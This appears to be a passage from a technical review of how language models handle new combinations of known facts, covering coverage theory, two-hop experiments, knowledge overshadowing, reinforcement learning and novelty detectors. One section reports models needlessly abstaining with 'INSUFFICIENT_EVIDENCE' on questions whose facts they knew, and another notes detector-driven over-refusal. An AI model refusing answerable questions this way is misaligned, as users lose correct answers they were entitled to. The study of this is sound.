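Several theories try to define in advance which new combinations a model should be able to handle. The one in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) is based on substitution. Suppose the training data gives the same birth year for "the author of *1984*" and "the author of *Animal Farm*". A learner might infer that the two phrases are interchangeable. If the data also gives a birthplace for the author of *1984*, the learner can then infer the birthplace of the author of *Animal Farm*.

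Two fragments are *functionally k-equivalent* if they share at least k contexts in the training data and produce the same result in every context they share. The *k-coverage* of a dataset is the set of inputs that can be reached from a training example through a chain of swaps between functionally k-equivalent fragments. A higher k requires more evidence for each swap.

Chang and colleagues trained transformers on artificial two-hop tasks with random facts, so that substitution was the main way to generalize. Accuracy rose with the amount of evidence, but outside coverage it stayed at about one in 50, the rate of guessing. With 5,000 training examples, every test item built from known steps was covered at k = 1, but the models needed about 20,000 examples to get them all right. Chang and colleagues also proved that for a learner relying on k-coverage, the number of examples needed grows roughly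 as n^(2.5 − 0.5/k), where n is the number of different symbols. The measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols requires nearly five times as much data. Making the model about 20 times larger did not change this.

Coverage doesn't guarantee that an inference is sound. Alice and Raul share one context, "lives in", with the same result, so they are equivalent at k = 1. Substituting Alice for Raul turns "Raul codes in" into "Alice codes in", which training completes with "Java", so the conclusion that Raul codes in Java is covered. Requiring more shared contexts would help, but two people can match in many ways and still use different programming languages.

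A model can't compute its own coverage either, because the calculation needs the training set, but its internal representations may partly reflect coverage. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, inputs with the same intermediate answer had similar representations, and the similarity was greater when there was more evidence. Inputs outside coverage did not group this way. But the researchers found this by comparing many inputs whose intermediate answers they already knew, which a model facing a single question can't do. And in a task where one input affected the result by two routes, the representations did not group by intermediate answer even when accuracy reached 96%.

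A new combination can also have the same effect as a familiar one. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences of text operations, such as sorting letters or keeping only the vowels. Models trained only on final outputs often succeeded on new sequences, but mostly when a training sequence had the same overall effect. Without such an equivalent, accuracy fell to nearly zero. The researchers identified equivalents by running pairs of sequences on 1,000 inputs and comparing the outputs. To make this check itself, a model would have to carry out the new combination correctly, which is the ability in doubt.

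Other theories rely on facts that are even harder to observe. A theorem in *Learning by Analogy* (2025) concerns the hidden factors that generate the data. Under this theorem, a new combination is safe if, for each factor, the possible values of its causes fall within the range that some training combination already allowed. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) uses a similar framework for language models' reasoning. Its definition of the allowed combinations can exclude incompatible ones, so the model doesn't have to discover which combinations are invalid.

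The most ambitious proposal is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework in *When Does Composition Compose?*, by Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and Shastry. Its guarantees limit the error with a stated probability. Its central condition, *compositional faithfulness*, measures how accurately a model's internal way of combining parts matches the true one. The researchers proved that faithful models need exponentially fewer training examples than unconstrained ones, and that the compositional structure collapses if the constraint during training is too weak. They also derived a "safety radius" that a developer can calculate from data about the parts, without testing any new combinations, and report that it predicts failures on several benchmarks.

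Such a certificate is useful only if its assumptions about how parts combine are true. Imagine two worlds in which each drug has the same effects on its own, but the drugs are dangerous together in only one of them. Data about the separate drugs would be identical in both worlds, so no calculation from that data could tell the worlds apart. Out-of-distribution detection in general has a similar limit. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that earlier work proved nobody can learn to do it reliably without assuming something about how the unusual inputs relate to the normal ones.

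Compositional faithfulness also describes a model's representation as a whole, but a model has to decide whether to abstain on each individual question. *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, proposes a measure with the same limitation. It tracks how consistently a network's internal activity responds when one part of the input changes. Across four transformer designs, it correlated at 0.94 with accuracy on new combinations. A developer could use it to choose between models, but it wouldn't help a chatbot decide which of two questions to decline.

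### When a phrase is more than the sum of its words

The additive argument applies to signals that score the parts separately, but a transformer doesn't have to process them separately. Each layer mixes information from different words, so the representation of "knee replacement" can change when "stamp collecting" appears earlier in the question. The model may therefore represent an interaction between the two topics even if a particular detector does not.

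Researchers can measure how far a combination's representation departs from the sum of its parts. Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, studied embedding models, which turn text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They added the vectors for the two halves of compounds such as "bookstore" and compared the total with the vector for the whole word. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, averaged about 0.85 for models from Google and Mistral and 0.61 for one from OpenAI.

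At a similarity of 0.85, the sum still leaves about 28% of the vector's squared length unexplained, and that remainder could hold plenty of information about the pair. But new compounds could not be identified by how far their vectors were from the sum. For Mistral's model, the average similarity was 0.854 for existing compounds and 0.862 for invented ones such as "zoodough". These are averages for short compounds in embedding models, so a chatbot's representation of a whole question might behave differently.

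*Adversarial Concept Search* provides better evidence that useful information about a specific pair exists. Its measure of interference is based on the angle between the model's representations of the two parts. A small angle means the representations overlap and may be hard to keep apart when the model needs both. The angle is an interaction term because it depends on both parts together, and researchers can calculate it without running the combined question.

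In a small Llama model, accuracy on two-hop questions fell as interference rose, with a correlation of −0.855 across groups of questions. The model knew both facts behind every question, so its errors were failures to combine them. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) also reports this weakness in modern models. All the questions in the Llama study had correct answers, so the result doesn't show that interference would identify an undetermined or invalid combination. The researchers calculated the angles themselves and did not test whether the model uses that information when it decides whether to answer.

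## Models trained on data where the missing combinations are known

When researchers train a model from scratch on invented text and withhold certain combinations, it can't answer questions about those combinations from memory. But such models are usually small, and their training text is much simpler than the web.

### Two-hop questions about invented people

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) ran a strict test of this kind in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, a birthplace, a university, a subject, an employer and a city of work. They split the people into two groups of 50,000 and gave each person one friend and one enemy from their own group.

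They then trained small models from scratch on single facts about everyone. For one group, called the exposed people, the training text also included two-hop statements such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford." It included no such statements for the rest, called the withheld people. The text might name a withheld person's friend in one place and give the friend's birthday in another, but it never connected the two. A question about the birthday of a withheld person's friend therefore requires a combination that was certainly absent from the training text, although the text contained the facts needed to answer it.

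Next, the researchers fine-tuned each model on questions about three quarters of the exposed people and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the withheld people. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and only an exact match counted as correct.

The nine versions of the experiment differed in the text that the researchers added to the basic biographies. Some of it was ordinary sentences, and some was "triples", a structured format that lists a person, a relation and a value. The two-hop text either left the friend unnamed, as above, or named her ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford"). These are the results for GPT-2 Small, an old design with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network):

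| Added training text | Exposed people, two-hop | Withheld people, two-hop | Withheld people, single facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Sentences, friend unnamed | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Sentences, friend named | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| Triples, friend unnamed | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Triples, friend named | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Triples, both kinds | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
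| Sentences, both kinds | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Sentences and triples, both kinds | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| All of the above | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

Accuracy on two-hop questions about withheld people never rose above 0.02, about the rate of guessing. Accuracy was much higher for exposed people, but only when some of the text did not name the friend. A sentence that names Delia Crane can probably teach a model where Delia was born without linking Marcus to Ashford.

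The last column shows that the models learned the single facts about withheld people less reliably, because the two-hop text took up 70% of the training mix. Some of the failures could therefore be due to missing facts. But when the researchers counted only questions for which the model had learned both single facts, the success rate on withheld people was 0.00 in every version. They also repeated the experiment with a newer design based on Llama. With triples that left the friend unnamed, that model got 99% of single facts about withheld people right, but only 1% of two-hop questions about them. It got 77% of two-hop questions about exposed people right.

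The success with exposed people may not be composition either. A model that has read "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" can answer a question about the friend's birthplace without knowing who the friend is. If the models were chaining two facts, they should have done better on questions where they knew both. In the highest-scoring version, they got 60% of those questions right, compared with 76% overall. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the added text taught associations with particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

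In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, models readily filled in a missing fact about an invented person, but those facts followed a pattern, such as everyone in Paris speaking French. No pattern predicts a friend's birthday, so the model has to look up the friend first and then the date.

The nine versions used only very small models, two relations and invented text. Without the added text, GPT-2 models with up to 774 million parameters also scored 0.01 on withheld people. The researchers argue that a larger model couldn't make up for the missing exposure, but they didn't test one. They also didn't let any model reason in writing.

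*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested larger models by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. Like Karmim's models, these could not combine two invented facts when they had to answer immediately, though they did well when they could write out their steps. If one of the two facts was real, they could sometimes answer correctly without writing out steps. The problem therefore isn't confined to tiny models, but it may be worst for facts that appear in only one kind of context in the training data, whereas well-known facts appear on the web in many combinations.

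### When one condition crowds out another

Accuracy scores don't show what a model says when it gets a combination wrong. One common kind of wrong answer ignores part of the question and fits the more familiar remainder. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) call this *knowledge overshadowing* in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. For a question with two conditions, A and B, they say that A overshadows B if

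p(y | AB) ≈ p(y | A)

Here p(y | AB) is the probability that the model gives the answer y when the question contains both conditions. If A overshadows B, adding B to the question hardly changes the answer.

When they asked OLMo for outstanding female AI scientists, for example, it listed Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are both men. By their count, OLMo's training data contained 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones. The list also included Fei-Fei Li, a woman, so the condition had some effect.

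To test whether the imbalance causes such errors, the researchers fine-tuned five models on invented facts and controlled how often each condition appeared. The sets covered the times and places of events, people's genders, and questions containing "not". The more common condition outnumbered the rarer one by between 10 to 1 and 100 to 1. They measured the results with a relative hallucination rate:

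R = (how often the model gives the common answer to the rare question) / (how often it gives the common answer to the common question)

Suppose most of the events in a training set happened in Dubai and a few in Istanbul. If the model answers "Dubai" for 80% of the Dubai events and 40% of the Istanbul events, R is 40% divided by 80%, or 0.5. Dividing by the Dubai accuracy corrects for a model that never learned the common answer properly.

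On questions about the times of events, as the ratio increased from 10:1 to 100:1, R rose from 46% to 71% for Llama 2 7B and from 17% to 26% for the much smaller Pythia 410M. All the training statements were consistent with one another, so the models did not learn these errors from false statements.

### The fitted law

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) turned this pattern into a formula in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. They trained models from scratch on random sequences of tokens, so that they knew exactly how often each statement occurred. Each pair of statements shared most of its tokens but differed in a short distinguishing part and in the answer. The researchers changed one of three variables at a time:

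- P, popularity: the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones.
- L, length: the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of its distinguishing part.
- S, size: the number of parameters in the model.

For each variable, they found that R rose in a straight line with the logarithm:

R = α log(P / P_c)

R = β log(L / L_c)

R = γ log(S / S_c)

The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. P_c, for example, is the popularity ratio at which the predicted rate reaches zero. The prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven tokens by their count, so L is 7 if "singer" is the distinguishing part. In their example, a model completes the prompt with Kim Jong Un, who fits the country but not the profession.

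Under this law, each doubling of a variable adds the same amount to R. If R is 30% at a ratio of 10 to 1 and 40% at 20 to 1, it should be 50% at 40 to 1. The line can't continue forever, because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The researchers used the lines from random tokens to predict error rates for models fine-tuned on ordinary language, and the predictions were off by 8% on average.

The law fits some results better than others. It predicts that the rate rises by the same amount each time the ratio doubles, but in the 2024 tests on the times of events, Llama 2's rate rose by 8 points when the ratio doubled from 25 to 50 and by 12 points when it doubled from 50 to 100. The fit is better evidence for the direction of the three effects than for exact rates.

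Length can affect larger models too. When the researchers asked GPT-4o about putting a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, it correctly gave a 0% chance of finding the cat alive, but it answered 50% when they described the full experiment with a dead cat. This is a single example from an old model, but it shows how a long, familiar description can outweigh the one word that makes a question unusual.

Overshadowing is relevant to new combinations because the rarer a pairing is, the more easily a common one can replace it. However, the rare statements in these experiments occurred at least once in training. The law doesn't cover a combination that never occurred, for which P would be infinite.

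### Removing a condition to see whether it matters

The definition of overshadowing also suggests a way to detect it. If the model's likely answers stay the same when a word is removed from the question, the model may not have been using that word. Both papers use versions of this test, removing or masking one token at a time and comparing the model's next-token probabilities.

One of their examples is a chatbot from the Qwen family, which named Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian, when asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning. Suppose the model gives "Bengio" a probability of 0.40 with the word "African" in the question and 0.44 without it. The comparison is:

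ln(0.40 / 0.44) ≈ −0.10

This is close to zero, so "African" made almost no difference. If the model had used the word properly, the probability might have dropped to 0.01, and the result would have been ln(0.01 / 0.44), or about −3.8. The full detector adds up these comparisons for all the likely answers and adjusts for answers that are likely only when the word is present.

The same numbers can help correct the answer. Suppose the model gives a Nigerian researcher a probability of 0.05 with "African" and 0.005 without it. Her score is ln(0.05 / 0.005), or about 2.3, compared with −0.10 for Bengio, so a system that ranks answers by this score would name her. In the 2025 paper, this kind of correction raised Llama 2's accuracy on overshadowed questions about time from 41% to 65%.

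The method is less impressive as a detector. In the 2024 paper, its F1 scores ranged from 42 to 84 out of 100, depending on the model and the task, and from 64 to 74 on questions about celebrities. The models hallucinated on more than 80% of the celebrity questions, so a detector that always predicted a hallucination would have scored about 90 if the detection test had the same proportion of hallucinations.

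Removing a word can also leave the answer unchanged because the word is irrelevant. "Which river runs through Paris in winter?" has the same answer without "in winter", and a model that says "the Seine" is correct. For the patient who asks about two drugs, removing one from the question could show that the model's answer was only about the other. It wouldn't show whether anyone knows their combined effect.

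### Checking that a model knows the parts

With a model already trained on web text, researchers can't control which combinations it has seen, but they can check that it knows the parts. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) do this with a "double gate". Each question combines several historical dates, as in "Which came first, the telephone or flight?" It counts only if the model first passes two checks:

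1. The model gives the right answer to every wording of each underlying fact.
2. It answers each sub-question correctly on its own.

The failure rate is the share of the remaining questions that the model gets wrong. Without the check on wordings, 15% to 44% of the questions that seemed like fair tests would have depended on facts the model did not know reliably.

Three open models with about eight billion parameters gave stable answers to 88% to 90% of the fact questions. When they had to compare the dates of two events more than 50 years apart, their results were very different:

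| Model | Failures | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0% | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 | 12% | 25 |
| DeepHermes-3 | 47% | 19 |

These samples are so small that a model with a true failure rate of almost 20% could plausibly answer 17 questions without a mistake, so the difference between the two Qwen models might be chance. On a larger set of 360 short questions, the failure rates were 0%, 11% and 16%. DeepHermes was still clearly worse than Qwen3, but by a much smaller margin.

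The automatic grader probably underestimated the performance of all the models. When a person checked 225 of its decisions, deliberately including many difficult ones, the grader had accepted only 57% of the answers the person considered correct. Yu and colleagues also reviewed 251 failures and attributed 28% of them to scoring or formatting problems.

Questions that needed more dates were much harder. Some asked the models to put events in order, and others asked which event fell within a certain period. Qwen2.5 failed 70% of the questions in the four-date group and 81% in the eight-date group.

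Models usually failed less often when they wrote out longer reasoning. The standard prompt allowed one to four sentences of reasoning. When the researchers turned on Qwen3's "thinking" mode, which let it write thousands of words before answering, its failure rate fell from 57% to 29% with four dates and from 92% to 23% with eight. Yu and colleagues describe this as a threefold to fivefold improvement, but these figures are closer to twofold and fourfold. Asking Qwen2.5 to reason step by step reduced its failure rate from 70% to 39% with four dates but made no difference with two.

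Many of these failures therefore don't reflect a permanent inability to combine the facts, and a model should usually try reasoning longer before it abstains.

### Scale and the variety of training combinations

Other controlled experiments show that networks can learn to handle new combinations if they train on enough different ones. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that larger datasets and larger networks were sufficient for this, provided the training tasks covered the range of possible tasks well enough.

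Research on images also suggests that the variety of training data matters more than the amount. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on unseen combinations when training included little variety. A network that represented its concepts additively could generalize perfectly after seeing each concept value in just two combinations. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that training on more combinations also helped image generators more than training on extra pictures of the same ones.

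In language models trained on web data, the ability to combine facts also improves with size, though not steadily. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how often models fail on a combination when they know both steps. The failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, but did not improve between the versions with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Reasoning in writing made a bigger difference. OpenAI's GPT-4o failed 49% of the time, while o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from about the same period, failed 18% of the time.

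Newer models can do some of this without writing out intermediate steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died (86, so the answer is radon). Gemini 3 Pro, which had to answer immediately, got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop questions right. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

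Greenblatt designed the questions so that their steps were unrelated and common guesses would rarely be right, but didn't check them against any training text. Users also can't turn off reasoning in Google's model, so there is a small chance that it sometimes reasoned without showing it. Even so, a rise from 10% to 60% is hard to explain by memory alone.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Karmim and colleagues. Gemini's training data probably mentions Tesla and radon in thousands of different contexts, while a withheld person appeared only in a short list of facts. A large model may be good at combining facts that appear in many contexts in its training data but bad at combining facts that appear in only one. If so, how common the parts are could help predict whether a model can answer questions about a new combination of them.

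### Reinforcement learning

Developers often train models by *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model tries to answer and receives a reward when it succeeds. In several recent studies, models learned composition better through reinforcement learning than through supervised fine-tuning.

In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, models trained only on chains of three steps. Adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning made their accuracy on unseen chains an average of 40 points higher than fine-tuning alone. They also became much better at the single steps, which they had never practiced separately. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* helps explain the advantage. When fine-tuned models got a new combination wrong, they often reproduced a familiar one from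 training, much as in overshadowing. Reinforcement learning reduced this tendency.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* provides the strongest controlled evidence, because the researchers knew everything in the model's training data. They first trained the model on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. It learned to solve withheld problems that it had rarely solved before the reward training, even with many more attempts.

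Researchers disagree about whether a model must see some worked combinations before reinforcement learning can help. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found that models could acquire new skills during reinforcement learning by composing ones they already had. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), models rewarded for solving chains of three to five problems improved substantially if they had earlier seen examples with two problems joined together, and not at all if they had seen only the separate skills. A possible reason is that a model that never solves a chain gets no reward to learn from.

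Training on separate skills may not be enough to teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), a test of mathematical reasoning, reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on individual skills above 69%, but the models mostly failed on problems that required two of those skills together. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on joined problems, where the second problem needs the answer to the first. A model with four billion parameters trained this way solved 69% of three-part problems, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

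The gains can be uneven. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Models learned to build expressions with shapes they had not seen in training, but some lopsided shapes remained difficult. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports only weak transfer to harder tasks that also required a skill absent from training.

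Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 with rewards on questions about two and four dates, and its failure rate on four-date questions fell from 70% to 25%. But they used 120 training questions, exactly the number of two-date and four-date questions in their benchmark, so the model may have been trained on the test questions. Longer questions, which they kept out of training, are better evidence, and the model improved less on them. Its failure rate fell from 79% to 60% with six dates and from 81% to 74% with eight.

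These results don't establish limits on AI in general, because the models studied are mostly small and *OMEGA* dates from mid-2025. Leading models have since solved open research problems in mathematics, which would be hard to do without combining known ideas in new ways. Mathematics is a favorable case, though, because a model can work at length and check its steps, whereas it can't check the joint effect of two untested drugs that way.

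### Whether the models noticed

Most of these experiments recorded only whether an answer was right. Two studies also measured something closer to awareness, and neither result is encouraging.

In the 2025 work on overshadowing, Zhang and colleagues asked models whether they were confident in the answer they were about to give. The models' stated confidence predicted 0% to 5% of the errors, depending on the task, while masking words predicted 18% to 53%. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about coming errors that was missing from their stated confidence. But the two chatbots, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, are old and small, and the masking method still missed at least 47% of the errors on every task.

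Yu and colleagues told their models to answer "INSUFFICIENT_EVIDENCE" if they were genuinely uncertain. The models gave this answer for invented people and places, but also for some combinations of facts they knew. One declined to say whether the discovery of penicillin or the end of World War I came first. Of the 251 failures the researchers reviewed, 27 were unnecessary abstentions like this one.

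How often Qwen2.5 abstained depended heavily on the prompt. Yu and colleagues gave it the same 122 questions, all about facts it knew, in three formats. It abstained on 3% when the prompt asked for a few sentences of reasoning, 25% when the prompt asked only for an answer, and 46% when the prompt was plain text. The combinations were equally new in all three formats, so recognizing newness can't explain the differences in abstention.

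Karmim and colleagues' two groups would make a good test of recognition. The questions have the same form, and a model can learn the single facts about both groups, but it can usually answer two-hop questions only about the exposed people. A model that recognized new combinations would answer those questions and express doubt when asked about the withheld people. The researchers scored only exact answers, so their results don't show whether the models were less certain about the withheld people.

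## Detectors tested on held-out combinations

When researchers know which combinations were missing from a model's training, they can test its accuracy on them and also check whether a warning score, calculated from the model's output or its internal numbers, is higher for them than for familiar combinations. Only a few studies have done this, mostly with small models or images.

### Early tests on commands and database queries

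In *Detecting Compositionally Out-of-Distribution Examples in Semantic Parsing*, Lukovnikov, Däubener and Fischer (2021) ran what they describe as the first study of this kind in semantic parsing, the task of translating sentences into commands or database queries. They used the CFQ splits of Keysers and colleagues, in which the training and test sets contain similar parts in different combinations. They also used SCAN, a dataset of instructions such as "run twice" paired with the corresponding actions.

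In SCAN's "jump" split, the training set includes "jump" by itself and phrases such as "run twice", and the test set contains phrases such as "jump twice". The "turn left" split works similarly. A third split tests longer sequences, and a fourth uses the same method as CFQ.

The researchers trained two kinds of network from scratch: transformers and GRUs, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time. They held back a random 10% of the training examples to serve as familiar ones. Then they measured how uncertain each network was while it wrote its translation. Two of their scores were:

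Average entropy = the mean, over all output tokens, of −Σ p log p

Total surprisal = −Σ log p(chosen token)

The first formula sums over every token the network could have produced next, and p is each token's probability. Entropy is 0 when the network gives one token all the probability, and it rises as the network spreads the probability more evenly. The second sum covers only the tokens the network produced, so it also tends to grow with the length of the translation.

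A single network can be confidently wrong, so the researchers also averaged the probabilities of several networks that had started training from different random settings. Where the networks disagree, the average is more spread out and the entropy is higher. These are the AUROCs for average entropy:

| Test set | One transformer | One GRU | Five transformers | Five GRUs | Three of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
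| SCAN, "jump" | 0.995 | 0.899 | 0.999 | 0.914 | 1.000 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 0.867 | 0.845 | 0.985 | 0.974 | 0.971 |
| SCAN, longer sequences | 0.798 | 0.936 | 0.930 | 0.946 | 0.973 |
| SCAN, new compounds | 0.881 | 0.910 | 0.968 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| CFQ, new compounds | 0.929 | 0.933 | 0.959 | 0.963 | 0.967 |

Combining transformers and GRUs in one group gave the best result on four of the five test sets, probably because transformers were better at detecting "jump" and GRUs were better at detecting longer sequences. The mixed group had six networks instead of five, which may explain a little of its lead. At a cutoff that caught 90% of the new CFQ questions, the mixed group wrongly flagged 4.8% of the familiar ones, compared with 18.7% for a single transformer.

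It's hard to tell from most of these splits whether the scores detect newness or errors, because the networks got nearly all the familiar examples right but at most 21% of the new ones. "Turn left" was the exception, because a single transformer translated 90% of the new commands correctly. If a system abstained on 90% of those commands, it would withhold correct translations for at least 80% of all the new commands. A detector that is better at spotting newness would therefore cause more over-refusal on this split.

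The transformer got all of the longer sequences wrong, but its entropy was a weaker signal on that split than on any other.

The nearly perfect score on "jump" may also result from the artificial training set. In training, "jump" appeared only as a complete command, so it stands out next to any other word. Stamp collecting and knee replacements each appear in thousands of contexts on the web, so neither would stand out in the same way.

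### Uncertainty about answers

Later work on parsing has mostly used these scores to find errors. *Neural-Symbolic Inference for Robust Autoregressive Graph Parsing via Compositional Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) reports that uncertainty about individual pieces of a parse helps detect errors even on unfamiliar data. In *Calibrated Interpretation*, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022) found that the match between a parser's confidence and its accuracy varies by model and dataset.

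Uncertainty can also differ greatly between sentences that are equally new. In *Real-World Compositional Generalization with Disentangled Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, Zheng and Lapata (2022) measured the newness of sentences for a German-English translation test. They counted the fewest word sequences from the training text that could be joined to make each sentence, then divided by the sentence's length. "Please report all changes here." and "You have disabled your javascript!" both scored 5/6, counting the punctuation mark. But uncertainty, measured as disagreement among ten transformers, was 0.054 for the first and 0.274 for the second. They wanted difficult sentences, so they kept the second and dropped the first. They also dropped the 2,000 most uncertain sentences, because these tended to be barely legible.

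*Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (Somov and Tutubalina, 2025) reports the closest test on larger language models. The models translated questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. One test set required new query structures made of familiar SQL elements, and another included questions the database could not answer.

For the models they fine-tuned, the warning score was the entropy at the most uncertain token in the query. They couldn't get full probabilities from GPT-4, so they used the average log probability of the tokens it wrote. They then fitted a filter on a sample of the test questions and used it to decide which of the other answers to reject. This table shows the percentage of all questions that got a correct query before and after filtering:

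| Model | New structures, before | New structures, after | Some unanswerable, before | Some unanswerable, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B | 74 | 40 | 71 | 63 |
| Llama 3 8B, fully fine-tuned | 70 | 17 | 64 | 51 |
| GPT-4 | 86 | 1 | 54 | 44 |

The filter caught between 61% and 96% of the wrong queries on new structures, depending on the model, but it also rejected most of GPT-4's and Llama's correct ones. It did better with T5, although the result varied widely between runs. On the set with unanswerable questions, the filters kept most of the correct queries and were better at catching attempts to answer irrelevant questions than at catching wrong queries for relevant ones.

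This experiment measures error detection, because every question in the first set required a new structure and there were no questions with familiar structures for comparison. There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of whether such scores can pick out new combinations of familiar concepts among the open-ended questions people ask chatbots.

### Familiar parts in the wrong arrangement

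Two detectors from 2026 examine combinations more directly. Both are vision systems, so neither one can say anything about a question.

The detector that Liu and colleagues built has one score for changed parts and another for parts that don't fit together. It needs no extra training and works in five steps:

1. A language model lists the visible parts of each class of object, such as the body and handle of a basket.
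2. CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions, helps locate each part. The system blurs the rest of the picture so that it can examine the parts one at a time.
3. The system calculates a *component shift score* from how well the parts match their descriptions.
4. It calculates a *compositional consistency score* from how well the arrangement of the parts matches a normal example.
5. It adds the two scores, giving the second a smaller weight. A low total means that the picture is unusual.

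For each class, the first score is:

Component shift score = P(class) × the average of P(part) over the class's parts

The system uses the class with the highest score. A cup and a basket both have a body and a handle, so a cup might score well even if training included only baskets.

To check the arrangement, the system picks a few small patches from each part and pairs them with similar patches in normal pictures. It then shifts, rotates or stretches the whole layout to line the pairs up as closely as possible, so a tilted basket doesn't lose many points. The second score is:

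Compositional consistency score = the average, over the pairs, of similarity × e^(−d²)

Here d is the distance that remains between two paired patches. A patch on the handle with a similarity of 0.9 contributes 0.9 if it lines up exactly, but only about 0.33 if it ends up one unit away. Distance depends on where the parts are relative to one another, so it is an interaction term of the kind an additive score lacks.

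Liu and colleagues tested the detector on two sets of strange compositions. For the first, an image generator drew objects with a part in an impossible position. The detector's AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.55 for MCM, a common *global* detector, which judges a picture by a single overall representation. For the second, they regrouped real photographs so that the test classes had parts similar to those in the training classes but arranged differently. The scores were much closer, at 0.75 for the detector and 0.69 for MCM.

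A *patch-based* detector, which checks small regions of the picture separately, also did badly. With a cutoff that accepted 95% of normal pictures, it accepted 94.5% of the objects with misplaced parts, so it barely distinguished the two. The new detector still missed many, accepting 46% of those objects and 67% of the regrouped photographs.

The generated pictures may also have been easier to detect for reasons other than their composition. The prompts asked for "a surreal industrial design prototype", which could affect the look of the whole picture. ViM, another global detector, doesn't check how the parts line up, but it scored 0.76 on the generated pictures and only 0.56 on the real photographs.

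Dai, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, look at which objects appear together. Their system divides a picture into a few "slots", and each slot votes for a class it knows. During training, the system records every pattern of votes that includes more than one class, such as two for "dog" and one for "cat". It then sorts each new picture into one of three groups:

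- In a *single* pattern, every slot votes for the same class. The score is the confidence of the most confident slot multiplied by the system's confidence about the whole picture.
- A *typical* pattern has several classes and matches a pattern from training. If the two classes have confidences p and q, their score simplifies to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).
- An *atypical* pattern has several classes but doesn't match any pattern from training. The score is just the highest confidence of any slot.

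High scores mean that a picture is normal. If the two confidences are 0.8 and 0.5, the picture scores 0.9 when its pattern is typical and 0.8 when it is atypical. To count as typical, the pattern must exactly match one produced in training. A picture with one vote for "dog" and two for "cat" would count as atypical if training had only produced the reverse.

About 55% of ordinary test pictures had typical patterns, while 68% of pictures from a very different collection had atypical ones. The method's AUROC was 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points higher than that of a leading rival, depending on the underlying image model. But these benchmarks mainly contain classes that were missing from training. Even the researchers' example of a dog and a shark in the ocean includes an unknown class, because training covered dogs but not sharks. The results therefore don't show whether the method can detect two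 familiar animals appearing together for the first time.

### Semantic entropy

Nobody can line up the parts of a question with a reference picture, so detectors for language models use other signals. One is how much the model's answers vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, have the model answer the same question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and calculate:

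Semantic entropy = −Σ p(meaning) × log p(meaning)

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example in which a very small Qwen model attempted a multiple-choice question five times and answered D, A, B, D and C. The probabilities are 0.4 for D and 0.2 for each of the others, so the semantic entropy is 1.92 bits. It would have been 0 if all five answers had been the same. The token entropy was 0.000, which is a little puzzling, because a model that gives "D" nearly all the probability should keep answering "D" unless the sampling settings or the prompt changed.

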